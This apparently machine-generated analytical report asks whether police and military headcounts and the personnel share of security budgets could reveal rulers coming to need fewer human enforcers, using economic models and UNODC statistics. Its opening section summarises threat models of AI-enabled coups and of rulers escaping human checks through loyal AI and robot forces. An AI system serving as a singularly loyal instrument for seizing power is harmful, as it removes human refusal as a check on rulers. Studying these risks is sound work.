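# Police and Military Headcounts and Personnel Spending as Signs That Rulers Need Fewer Human Enforcers

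## Rulers' dependence on police and soldiers, and two ways to measure it

Enforcers are the police officers, soldiers, paramilitaries, security agents and guards who carry out state coercion. Rulers have always needed them, and so have had to pay them and stay on tolerable terms with them. Political thinkers have long treated that need as a restraint on power, because enforcers can defect by refusing orders, standing aside or changing sides. In the past few years, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that this restraint may not last. They argue that software could do much of the surveillance, and drones and robots could do much of the policing and fighting, so that rulers would need far fewer people.

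The number of police or soldiers per person and the share of security budgets spent on people rather than on equipment and systems might each show whether rulers are coming to need fewer human enforcers. Governments and researchers collect both for other reasons, so it is an open question whether these statistics can measure that change.

### Why coercion takes people, and what the people can do about it

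When a ruler orders a square cleared, the order passes through a minister and a commander to the police or soldiers who carry it out, and each of them has to go along with it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this dependence part of a larger argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because none of them could run without people. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, intelligence services and military.

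Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's security forces restrain it in two ways. First, the government cannot antagonize these forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or let someone else do so. Second, enforcers have discretion, and a whole organization or a single member can refuse an order.

The two restraints work differently, which affects how they can be measured. Fear of antagonizing the forces restrains rulers before they give any order, and how many people it protects depends on whom the forces recruit. An army that recruits in every district gives the government a reason to be careful in every district, whereas a guard regiment from one loyal region gives it a reason to be careful mainly in that region. Some rulers have recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they police, which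 weakens the restraint without reducing the number of officers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum post, compares this old practice to autonomous weapons.

When a ruler gives an order, enforcers' power to block it by refusing depends less on how many enforcers the state employs than on the required enforcers, meaning the smallest number of people who must obey for the order to be carried out. That number may be far below the number on the payroll. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korean commanders' refusal of orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 as a check that probably prevented something worse. Their refusal mattered because the orders had to pass through them.

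Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the apparatus and making surveillance wider and more accurate. They think this could happen without a tyrant, because rivalry between states pushes governments to adopt whatever works, and AI may cost less than officials over the long run. AI systems also don't build a power base, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience, provided that their controllers actually control them. A government might take each step for respectable reasons and still end up with a force that no longer restrains it.

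*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, deals with the deliberate version. Forethought, which published it, is a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper begins from the same observation, that even dictators rely on others, and asks what happens if a leader can replace those others. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human personnel, but an AI workforce could be built to obey one person or a small group, which the paper calls singular loyalty. If such systems controlled robots and drones that could fully stand in for soldiers, one person might stage a coup without any human support, and could afterwards discard any allies who had helped. The paper describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as "a crucial check on power" throughout history, and replacing soldiers would remove that check. *Preparing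 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more briefly that dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that an automated army and police would end that need.

Under Forethought's conditions, the AI must surpass top human experts in the relevant fields, do physical as well as mental work, and be widely used in the military. Forethought also expects resistance, since armed forces will be cautious and many people will insist that military AI follow the law, not just the leader. It worries that a war, a crisis or a head of state who pushes hard enough could override this resistance.

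Their argument that a coup would not require automating the whole army is a problem for any measure based on headcounts. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a few battalions' worth of loyal machines could be dangerous even if the number of soldiers had barely changed. Forethought also describes a leader or company quickly and secretly building a robot force, which would not appear in published staffing figures at all. Annual statistics are better suited to tracking the slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to detecting a sudden seizure of power.

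### Mass armies and political weight

The idea that the size of an army shapes a country's politics is much older than AI. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population under arms. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, he held that military organization shapes society mainly by determining who can use violence, and that economic power ultimately derives from that ability. When war takes a large part of the population, those at the top need the cooperation of those at the bottom and have to share more with them, but inequality tends to grow when a small, well-equipped force is enough and can easily suppress everyone else. Even in 1954, Andreski thought that better transport and communications, together with the growing superiority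 of organized forces over unarmed people, would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the whole world.

According to the democratic version of the argument, mass armies gave ordinary people political influence. Armoured horsemen were expensive and took a long time to train, which suited aristocracies. Firearms gave larger armies the advantage, and governments that needed many soldiers had to offer something in return. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, give public schooling and wider political rights as examples of what states conceded when they needed a motivated army from the general population.

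Historians and political scientists disagree about how much of democracy can be explained by rulers' dependence on soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, says that conscription's contribution to democratization is still somewhat debated but that it surely helped. Readers who replied to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raised sharper objections. One pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Another argued nearly the reverse of the standard story, saying that ordinary people gain power when the most effective fighters are well trained, reasonably prosperous and able to organize, like the heavy infantry of Athens, and that interchangeable peasants with guns gain little. A third doubted that robots could replace riflemen in holding hostile territory, since a government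 without legitimacy would face endless insurgency unless it was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants.

The objection about dates seriously weakens the claim that mass armies produced democracy. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that a ruler who needs many willing people must keep them willing, and the two measures depend only on that narrower claim. The objection about skill is a bigger problem for the measures. If enforcers have leverage because they are hard to replace, a small force of specialists might have more leverage over a ruler than a large force of conscripts, and a falling headcount would wrongly suggest that the ruler had become less dependent on enforcers.

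### The two measures

The headcount rate is police or military personnel per 100,000 inhabitants:

headcount rate = 100,000 × personnel / population

The personnel share is the part of a force's spending that goes on pay, pensions and benefits:

personnel share = personnel spending / total spending

An invented country of 12 million people has 36,000 police officers and a police budget of $2.4 billion, of which $1.8 billion goes to pay, pensions and benefits. Its police headcount rate is 300 per 100,000 people and its personnel share is 75%. The two figures need not move together, since a pay rise with no change in staff raises the personnel share but not the headcount rate.

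The military headcount rate is Andreski's ratio on a different scale, with 1% of the population under arms equal to 1,000 per 100,000. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) runs from 1816 to 2022. Our World in Data (2026) also has a series of police officers per 1,000 people, taken from a dataset that the political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman built to measure state capacity. Sources differ on who counts as personnel, usually over civilian staff, reservists and paramilitaries. Our World in Data warns that a switch in its population data can produce a small jump in the rate between 2016 and 2017 even where the number of soldiers did not change. In a country whose population is growing fast, the rate can fall for years while the force expands.

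The personnel share requires a budget with its parts separated. Defence budgets usually have four:

- Personnel: pay, pensions and benefits.
- Operations and maintenance: running costs such as fuel, repairs and services, and often software subscriptions and contractors.
- Procurement: the purchase of weapons, vehicles, sensors and other equipment.
- Research: the development and testing of new equipment and software.

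Procurement and research together are a fair approximation of spending on equipment and systems. Operations and maintenance is the difficult category, because it mixes people with machines. A private guard on contract is a human enforcer whose wages may appear there, and a subscription to a facial recognition service is a machine whose cost may appear there as well. A fall in the personnel share shows that money has moved away from the payroll, and the rest of the budget has to show where it went. (Buying a drone also pays people, in the factory that makes it. But a ruler does not have to order factory workers into a crowd, so their wages belong on the equipment side.)

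*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, notes that payments to workers have stayed at around 60% of US output for more than a century, and treats a fall in that share as one sign that an economy needs people less. The share of police and military spending that goes to personnel can serve as a rough equivalent for how much rulers need human enforcers.

### What the measures should show if the argument is right

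Substitution means that machines do work that enforcers did, so the same result needs fewer enforcers. If this happens, headcounts and personnel spending should both fall while the state's coercive reach holds or grows. Coercive reach means how many people a state can watch, find, arrest or disperse, and over how much territory. But machines can also make enforcers more useful, which can lead a government to keep or add them.

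The clause about coercive reach is essential because headcounts can also fall for other reasons. A state that loses half its police and half its control of the streets is failing, and a state that makes peace with its neighbours may cut its army without replacing soldiers with machines. The pattern fits only where a state keeps its coercive power with fewer people.

The argument about AI also reverses the way political scientists normally read these figures. The most common indicator of a state's coercive capacity is the ratio of military personnel to the population or the workforce, so a large force is read as a sign of a strong state and a shrinking one as a sign of a weaker state. Some researchers add military spending per head because it also reflects sophistication and surveillance. If AI can replace human enforcers, the same headcount measures how much rulers depend on them, and a fall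 could accompany a gain in strength. Both readings can be right at different times. Headcount approximates power while machines do little of the work, but the approximation gets worse as machines do more, and nobody knows in advance when it will stop being useful.

There is no agreed measure of coercive reach. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems and authoritarian practices, defines coercive capacity as the extent to which an executive monopolizes force and other forms of compulsion. This definition concerns who holds coercive power, so a government could score highly on it while controlling very little of its territory.

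### Whether anyone has used the numbers this way

Nobody appears to have proposed or tested the headcount rate and the personnel share as signs that rulers need fewer enforcers. The closest work falls short of this in different ways.

Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of human influence over the state and suggest tracking the role of AI in security apparatuses, but they do not mention staffing or budgets. Forethought's recommendations against AI-enabled coups include rules for military AI, audits and oversight of procurement, but no staffing indicator. Its later post on government deployment lists "figuring out what to monitor" as work that still needs doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closest in method. It suggests that tools like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might detect a gradual loss of human control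 over military AI, but it does not specify which data series to use and describes the concept as still lacking a formal framework.

Existing indices don't measure how much rulers depend on police and soldiers. Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, scored 27 countries on 117 indicators in a pilot index of their exposure to backsliding that AI makes worse. They left out the use of AI inside the executive branch, explaining that such scenarios are hard to turn into indicators because they rest on strong assumptions about how governments deploy the systems. The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift* tracks whether governments use the military, police or intelligence services for internal repression or to protect the regime. The security apparatus indicator of the Fragile States Index, a long-running country ranking, covers attacks, mutinies,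 coups, organized crime and public trust in domestic security. These measures all concern how a force behaves or what threatens it, so a force could score well on every one while its human members became unnecessary.

The gap probably exists partly because the field is new. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people are working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and that fewer do so full time.

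## How replacing people with machines would change headcounts and budgets

Cheaper machines do not necessarily lead a force to employ fewer people or spend a smaller share of its budget on them. The effect depends mainly on how easily machines can do the work that people do, and on whether the ruler uses the savings to shrink the force or to buy more coercion. Economists have worked out most of this logic for firms and whole economies, and a few have applied it to armed forces.

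### The substitution formula

Suppose that a force produces some result, such as a given coercive reach, with L people and K machines. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much machines matter to the result. The elasticity s reflects how readily machines replace people. Gulichsen and Pedersen (2012), in *Realkostnadsvekst i Forsvaret*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, apply this function to armed forces. They define s as the percentage by which equipment and other goods per person rise when pay rises by 1% relative to their price. If s is 0, people and machines are useful only in fixed proportions, like one driver per truck. If s is very large, a small change in prices makes the force switch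 almost entirely to whichever is cheaper. (At exactly s = 1 the function takes the simpler form K^a × L^(1−a).)

A force that wants the most for its money shifts spending until the last dollar spent on people adds as much to the result as the last dollar spent on machines. Let w be the yearly pay of one person and r the yearly cost of one machine. This condition then determines the number of machines per person:

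K/L = (a/(1−a))^s × (w/r)^s

Personnel spending is w × L and machine spending is r × K, so

personnel spending / machine spending = ((1−a)/a)^s × (w/r)^(1−s)

The exponent 1−s determines whether the personnel share rises or falls. When machines become 1% cheaper relative to pay, the force uses about s% more machines per person but pays 1% less for each. The personnel share therefore rises if s is below 1, because the lower price outweighs the extra machines, and falls if s is above 1. Gulichsen and Pedersen note that the shares stay constant through every price change only when s is exactly 1.

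Prices enter the formula only as the ratio w/r, so a pay rise has the same effect on the personnel share as a fall in machine prices, and someone who saw only the share could not tell which had happened. Gulichsen and Pedersen show that the relevant machine price is the price per effective unit, so a drone that does twice the work at the same price is equivalent to a drone at half the price. The formula therefore covers improvements in software as well as falling hardware costs.

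### When machine prices halve

The figures below are illustrations for a hypothetical force with an annual budget of $10 billion. Half the budget pays 100,000 people $50,000 each, and the other half pays for machines. The value of a is 0.5, and one unit of machines costs $50,000 a year, so the ratio of wages to machine prices, w/r, starts at 1. Machine prices then halve, which raises w/r to 2.

| Elasticity s | Personnel share | People, if the budget stays at $10bn | People, if the result stays the same | Budget needed for the same result |
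|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 117,000 | 85,000 | $7.3bn |
| 1 | 50% | 100,000 | 71,000 | $7.1bn |
| 2 | 33% | 67,000 | 44,000 | $6.7bn |

With s = 0.5, the ratio of personnel to machine spending is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so people take 1.41/2.41 of the budget, or 59%. At $50,000 each, that money pays for about 117,000 people. Machines now cost less, and the force has spent part of the savings on recruits. With s = 1, the personnel share and the headcount stay the same, although the force now has twice as many machines. With s = 2, both the share and the headcount fall.

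These results assume that the ruler keeps spending $10 billion, in which case the force's output rises by 37% to 50%, depending on s. A ruler who wants only the original output can get it for less money, and the headcount then falls in every row. With s = 0.5, the force shrinks from 100,000 people to 85,000, while the personnel share of its spending rises from 50% to 59%. Machines have replaced people, yet someone watching the budget would conclude that the force had come to rely more on people.

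More generally, cheaper machines reduce headcount when s is larger than the responsiveness of the ruler's demand, which is the percentage by which the ruler buys more coercion when its price falls by 1%. That responsiveness is 1 for a ruler with a fixed budget and 0 for a ruler who wants a fixed result. It might be 2 or more for a ruler who finds many new uses for cheap coercion, and that ruler's force could keep growing even if machines replaced people fairly easily. The personnel share depends on s and on prices but not on how much coercion the ruler buys, which is the main reason to look at both the share and the headcount.

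### How easily armed forces have replaced people so far

Estimates of s for armed forces are few, and they differ. MacDonald (2010), in *Economics of Military Outsourcing*, a doctoral thesis on the British armed forces, reviews two earlier ones. Ridge and Smith, using British data for 1953 to 1987, put s at around 1, though they had no figures for military pay. A comparison of countries in 1976 put it at about 0.6. MacDonald assembled a series for military pay and estimated how far the number of service personnel falls when real pay rises and real defence spending stays the same. The thesis found almost no effect for 1970 to 2000. The estimate had the wrong sign but was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extending the data to 2006 gave the same result.

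MacDonald lists serious weaknesses in the method. It assumes that armed forces minimize costs, but other research has found overstaffing in the British forces. It also needs a measure of what the forces produce, and since none exists, it uses defence spending instead. Smith (2025), in *Defence Output*, describes the same problem in national accounts, which usually treat defence output as equal to its inputs and so show no productivity growth. A force that kept its full reach with half the people and half the money would appear to have lost half its output. MacDonald's "capital" also includes everything except service personnel, even civilian staff, so the estimate does not isolate machines. The estimate is weak evidence that s is zero, but somewhat better evidence that s was below 1 before AI.

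Research on other sectors points the same way. Gulichsen and Pedersen found little empirical work on defence, but they cite a 1992 study that put s between 0 and 1 for local fire services, perhaps the service most similar to policing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites recent estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for whole economies.

If s is below 1, the personnel share is a poor measure of how much a force uses machines. Jones and Tonetti point to computers in American business. The share of income paid to owners of computers and related technology rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously, because prices fell faster than use grew. A police force could, for the same reason, fill its streets with cameras and its control rooms with software while spending a shrinking share of its budget on them.

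Law can also hold s down. Norwegian ministries have controlled how many staff-years each military unit may use, and budget rules have limited how much money a unit may move between types of cost. Gulichsen and Pedersen treat a fixed staffing level as equivalent to s = 0, whatever the technology allows. A statutory minimum headcount for a whole force would keep its numbers level while machines took over the work, until a legislature or ruler changed the minimum.

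### A falling share when nobody has left

The personnel share is average pay times headcount, divided by the budget. In growth rates, that becomes

growth of the share = growth of pay + growth of headcount − growth of the budget

The identity is exact for logarithms and a good approximation for changes of a few per cent. It holds whatever a force is trying to achieve, and it shows that headcount is only one of three factors that change the share.

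The same invented force starts with 100,000 people and a budget of $10 billion. This time, a threat from abroad leads the government to raise the budget to $16 billion, and to raise pay by 10% to keep people from leaving. Personnel spending goes from $5 billion to $5.5 billion, and its share of the budget falls from 50% to about 34%. (Subtracting the 60% budget increase from the 10% spending increase would wrongly suggest that the share had halved. Changes this large need logarithms, which give the correct fall of about 31%.) The new share is close to the 33% in the example with s = 2, but there a third of the force had gone, while here every enforcer remains, so the headcount distinguishes the two cases.

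The personnel share can also stay the same while headcount falls. If a government dismisses a fifth of its soldiers and pays the rest 25% more, the personnel share of an unchanged budget does not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Governments that professionalize their armies often do something like this. Rearmament and pay are among the most common reasons the share changes, so a fall in the share is weak evidence of automation until one has worked out how much of it came from headcount, pay and the total budget.

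### Equipment bursts, software and contractors

The r in the substitution formula is the yearly cost of having a machine, with its price spread over its working life. Budgets instead record what the government spends in a given year, and governments buy equipment in bursts. Suppose a force spends $5 billion a year on people and $3 billion on running costs, and also needs $20 billion of equipment that lasts ten years. If it spreads the purchases evenly over the ten years, its personnel share is 50% every year. If it spreads them evenly over the first four, the share is 38% in those years and 63% in the other six, even though the force has the same people throughout.

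Bursts of buying can also make the two measures move in the wrong order. New equipment needs trials, training and new units before it can replace anyone, so staff cuts may come years after the purchase. If the force in this example dismissed 20,000 people, a fifth of its enforcers, after the buying ended, its personnel share would rise from 38% to 57% ($4 billion out of $7 billion). Averaging the share over the life of the equipment removes most of this problem, but it also delays any signal by years.

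Software makes it harder to separate spending on people from spending on machines within operations and maintenance. A force that once bought a surveillance system with procurement funds may now rent a similar one as a yearly service, paid for from operations and maintenance. Renting still lowers the personnel share because the payment counts towards total spending, but procurement and research spending may stay flat or even shrink as the force automates.

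Contractors are the most misleading item, because replacing staff with contractors can change headcounts and budgets in the same way as replacing them with software. Suppose that the invented force dismisses 10,000 people and spends the $500 million it saves on software that does their work. Its headcount falls to 90,000 and its personnel share to 45%, while operations and maintenance rises by $500 million. If it spends the $500 million on 10,000 private guards instead, every published figure is the same, although the ruler depends on as many people as before. MacDonald reports that the United States had 0.017 contractors per uniformed member of the armed forces during the Gulf War, but 0.87 in Iraq and 1.63 in Afghanistan by September 2009. Governments sometimes hire contractors because they do not count as soldiers, and MacDonald notes that the United States used them partly to get around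 limits on troop numbers. Telling guards from software requires contract data, or at least a breakdown of operations and maintenance into services that people perform and services that software performs.

### The last human task

The substitution formula also assumes that the weight a stays constant, so the division of work between people and machines changes only when prices change. Automation in the stricter sense changes the weight itself, because machines take over tasks that only people could do. In the framework Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*, this displacement of workers always reduces the share of income that goes to them. New tasks in which people have the advantage bring workers back in and raise that share, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades partly to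 faster displacement and weaker reinstatement. In a police force, facial recognition might displace officers who search through footage but create work for officers who check the many possible matches and go out to find the suspects.

Cheaper machines and newly automated tasks can therefore push the personnel share in opposite directions. With s = 0.5, halving machine prices raised the share in the invented force from 50% to 59%. If machines also take over enough tasks to raise a from 0.5 to 0.7, the share is 48% and the headcount is 96,000. Both are close to their starting values, although machines now do more of the tasks. Over a long enough period, automation may have the larger effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as data accumulates. It finds that when tasks are complements or only weak substitutes, the spread of automation eventually outweighs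 the effect of cheaper machines, and nearly all income goes to capital. This is a long-run limit, and the paper doesn't estimate when it would be reached.

Headcounts may give little early warning, because partial automation can raise employment before full automation cuts it. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a job with two essential parts, only one of which machines can do at first. As machines improve, people move into the other part. Once everyone has moved, better machines make people more valuable. People's share of output rises towards 100%, and employment rises too if they can choose how much to work. But if machines can also do the remaining part and are productive enough, people and machines become substitutes, and both the human share of output and employment fall towards zero.

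In policing, suppose the job consists of finding people and physically detaining them. Cheap surveillance finds more suspects, which makes each officer who can carry out an arrest more useful, so a government might reasonably hire more of them. Headcount would rise as long as only people could make arrests. Once a robot could detain someone safely and reliably, the same surveillance system would become a reason to dismiss officers. The earlier figures would not have predicted these cuts, because partial automation would have been raising headcount until then.

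Real jobs have more than two parts, so the decline is late and steep rather than instantaneous. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a person keeps a job as long as any of its core tasks still needs a human. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each job in a force of 100,000 has ten core tasks, and that machines are equally likely to be able to do any of them, independently of the others. The chance that machines can do a whole job is then the automated share of tasks raised to the tenth power.

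| Share of tasks that machines can do | Jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99,900 |
| 80% | 89,000 |
| 90% | 65,000 |
| 95% | 40,000 |
| 99% | 9,600 |
| 100% | 0 |

Machines can do half of all tasks before one job in a thousand disappears, and about two thirds of jobs disappear only as machines take over the last tenth of the tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that when the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, machines can take over several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually. They also argue that common measures of exposure to AI, which count the tasks in an occupation that machines could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. So even if AI could do 60% of police tasks, the police force would not necessarily shrink by 60%.

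The arithmetic in the table is probably too stark, because forces can redraw jobs. If machines did half of each officer's work in a force of 100,000, the government could combine the remaining work and keep 50,000 officers. How far this is possible depends on the work. Analysts who watch screens can each cover more screens, so their numbers could fall early and gradually. Patrols and arrests need a certain number of people in a particular place at a particular time, even if software writes the officers' reports, so the number of street officers might fall late. Separate counts of desk staff and street officers would therefore be more informative than a total headcount. Economic models also differ on how late the break would come. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when the last bottlenecks are gone, while in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth can accelerate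 once the vast majority of them are gone.

Rulers might also come to need fewer human enforcers without shrinking the existing force. Growiec's example of full automation is photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, and partial automation had helped it grow for decades. Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen, let people share pictures with almost no human labour, and Facebook bought it for over $1 billion in 2012. Instagram's workforce was new, rather than a gradually reduced version of Kodak's. A ruler could similarly build up a separate robot force, as in Forethought's scenario, while police headcounts held steady.

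Pay might give some warning if headcounts do not. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. Wages first rise with automation, then collapse as full automation approaches, but they can rise forever if enough very hard tasks remain. Rising pay for enforcers would thus fit either path, but a sustained fall in pay relative to comparable jobs would be harder to explain without automation. However, government pay scales adjust slowly, and a ruler who fears a mutiny may keep enforcers' pay high after their work has lost its value.

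The same model also includes jobs that a society reserves for people even when machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs can keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Similarly, a law allowing only human officers to make arrests or decide to shoot would keep the headcount and the personnel share up for as long as it lasted. The sudden drop would then come when the ruler repealed the law, possibly years after the machines were ready.

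## Police numbers and police budgets: the UNODC data

Detecting any of these changes in a real police force requires counts that are comparable from year to year. Most international police figures come from the UN Survey of Crime Trends and Operations of Criminal Justice Systems (UN-CTS), which the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) runs and governments fill in. Its headcounts show roughly how heavily policed most countries are, but they are poorly suited to detecting a slow decline in the number of enforcers. The researchers who examined its budget figures most closely refused to use them.

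### How governments report

The survey dates from a General Assembly resolution of 1972 and now goes out every year. UNODC describes the procedure in an explanatory note for governments, *The United Nations Survey on Crime Trends*. Usually in May, UNODC sends the questionnaire to a national focal point, typically an official in the interior ministry, justice ministry or statistical office. The focal point gathers answers from police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, checks them for gaps and inconsistencies, and returns a single file. Some questions appear only every second year. Governments also submit a metadata file explaining their definitions and counting rules. They complete it once and should update it whenever the rules change, because otherwise a change in the rules looks like a change in the size of the force.

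UNODC then compares the answers with other sources, according to *Access and Functioning of Justice*, its notes to a group of tables updated in July 2026. EU members, their close partners and candidate countries also send their answers to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for validation. UNODC sometimes adds figures from elsewhere, but only after the government concerned has reviewed them.

Eurostat asks countries to confirm or correct values that look unexpected before it publishes them. It does not adjust national figures, and it flags years in which a change of method breaks a series. It advises users to compare trends rather than levels, on the assumption that a country's recording practices stay fairly constant. That advice suits this report, which asks whether police forces are shrinking.

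All these checks test whether a number is consistent with other numbers. Nobody outside the government counts the officers. If a government leaves its secret police out every year, the series will be stable, and consistency checks are unlikely to catch the omission.

### Which governments answer

*Criminal Justice Personnel and Socio-Economic Development* (Burnham, 1980) reported that about 60% of member states answered a UN survey of criminal justice staff in 1977. *International Statistics on Crime and Justice* (Harrendorf, Heiskanen and Malby, 2010) brought together UN-CTS answers from every region for the first time. Its staffing chapter, by Stefan Harrendorf and Paul Smit, still appears to be the fullest published audit of the police counts, although its newest figures are for 2006. The chapter gives police headcount rates for 97 countries and territories, each for the latest year available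 from 2000 onwards.

China, Russia, Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not among the 97. The same chapter lists prosecutors and judges for all of them except Iran, so the other four governments had answered other parts of the survey. Algeria, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia also have a figure for prosecutors but none for police. Either the governments did not supply a police count or Harrendorf and Smit discarded it as unreliable. Either way, a count of Chinese police has to come from another source.

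Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan are also missing, while Belarus, Azerbaijan, Myanmar and Bahrain did report. Some states lack the statistics. In the book's introduction, Kauko Aromaa, who directed the UN-affiliated crime research institute in Helsinki, wrote that many governments could answer only in part or not at all. He was less forgiving of governments that had the data but did not respond.

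The European data are the best-documented part of the collection. Eurostat and UNODC have collected them jointly since 2014, and the European Institute for Gender Equality reports that they have covered 38 jurisdictions since 2019. Most of these jurisdictions have elected governments and courts that can restrain the police. The rulers who would gain most from replacing their enforcers are more likely to be outside this group, where missing or selective answers are harder to notice.

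### Who counts as police

The tenth round of the survey, which supplied the newest figures in the 2010 audit, defined police as staff of public agencies whose main work is preventing, detecting and investigating crime and apprehending suspects. Governments were to leave out support staff, such as secretaries and clerks. The definition had been consistent since the sixth round.

Forces don't divide so neatly in practice. Harrendorf and colleagues warn that a national count may or may not include:

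- traffic police, court police and municipal police or city guards
- border police, customs officers and tax police
- gendarmerie (police with military organization) and military police
- secret police
- reserves and cadets

Some countries count the police officers they employ, while others count budgeted posts. If the invented country from earlier in this report had 36,000 police posts, 8% of them vacant, switching from counting posts to counting officers would cut its reported force to about 33,100 without anyone leaving. Moving officers between agencies can change the count even more. If the same country moved 5,000 officers from the police to a new interior-ministry guard, its police count could fall by 14%. The ruler would still depend on as many people as before, and those in the new guard might be more dangerous.

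The rule about support staff can hide the replacement of people by AI, because much of the work that AI can do soonest is desk work. The New York City Police Department employs about 36,000 officers and 19,000 civilians, according to UNODC's *Guidelines for the Production of Statistical Data by the Police* (2022). A count of officers alone would leave out more than a third of its staff. Suppose the department replaced 3,600 patrol officers with 3,600 civilian analysts who watch camera feeds. Its officer count would fall by 10%, although it employed as many people as before. If software later replaced all the analysts, the count would not change.

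The figures also exclude private guards and employees of technology vendors, so a force that hands patrols or data work to companies appears to shrink. Harrendorf and colleagues consider the private sector important enough in many countries to make comparisons of police numbers even more doubtful.

UN-CTS counts everyone who works in an adult prison, including managers, therapists, maintenance workers and cooks. Harrendorf and colleagues point out that technical security and architecture can greatly reduce the number of guards a prison needs. But the survey does not separate staff by function, so a prison service could cut guards, hire the same number of health workers, and report an unchanged total. Staff numbers in adult prisons were rising in any case, by a median of 1.2% a year relative to population.

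### What the 2010 audit found

The median country had 303.3 police officers per 100,000 people. The mean was higher, at 341.8, because a few small states had very high rates, such as Bahrain (1,867), Brunei (1,087) and Kuwait (1,065). The standard deviation was 241.5, about 70% of the mean. Regional medians ranged from 187 in Africa to 436 in the Near and Middle East.

Harrendorf and colleagues found that population explains about 87% of the variance in the total number of police. This is weak evidence that the counts are accurate. Large countries have more police, just as they have more teachers, so the correlation would be high even if the counts were rough. Police numbers per head still vary enormously. Kuwait reported 13 times as many officers per head as Bangladesh, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from differences in who was counted as police.

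Syria reported 10 officers per 100,000 people and Venezuela 16. The audit treats both figures as incomplete, which is surely right, since both states had visible and active police. Only two other countries, Bangladesh and Kenya, reported fewer than 100. Harrendorf and Smit inferred that every country needs some minimum number of police to provide basic security. That was sensible in 2010, but if machines ever allowed a state to police itself with 40 officers per 100,000 people, a careful statistician applying this rule might discard the figure as an error and miss the warning.

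The audit also gives reason to doubt that UN-CTS could supply the missing measure of coercive reach. The survey records how many people the police suspect, arrest or caution, so one could divide suspects by officers and see whether the ratio rises as machines make a force more productive. The median was 2.4 suspects per officer, but the ratio ranged from 0.1 in Serbia to 46 in Finland, and the rates of police and suspects were essentially uncorrelated across countries (0.02). Legal definitions of a suspect and the tasks police perform vary too much to compare the ratio between countries. It might still be meaningful within one country whose criminal law had not changed. But it would miss the people whom surveillance deters from becoming suspects, and deterrence may be an authoritarian ruler's main aim.

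### Large falls without AI

The audit gives an average yearly change in the headcount rate for 63 of the 97 countries and territories, over periods of three to eleven years that end by 2006. The mean and median of these changes are both about zero, and the standard deviation is about 2.5 percentage points. The standard deviation measures how much the long-run averages differ between countries, not how much a typical country's rate varies from year to year.

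Some of the sustained falls were large:

| Place | Years | Officers per 100,000, start | Officers per 100,000, end | Total fall | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1995–2006 | 280.5 | 191.2 | 32% | −3.4% |
| Chile | 1994–2004 | 272.4 | 187.6 | 31% | −3.7% |
| Lithuania | 1995–2006 | 480.9 | 333.5 | 31% | −3.3% |
| Estonia | 1995–2006 | 344.7 | 240.8 | 30% | −3.2% |
| Hong Kong | 1995–2006 | 625.8 | 445.5 | 29% | −3.0% |
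| Israel | 1995–2004 | 437.0 | 330.1 | 24% | −3.1% |

A fall of 3.4% a year for ten years leaves about 71% of the original rate (0.966^10), a 29% loss. The hypothetical force of 100,000 people in the previous section also shrank by 29% when machine prices halved, s was 1 and the ruler wanted only the original result. Rates in Sweden and Chile fell by that much before police forces had any significant AI.

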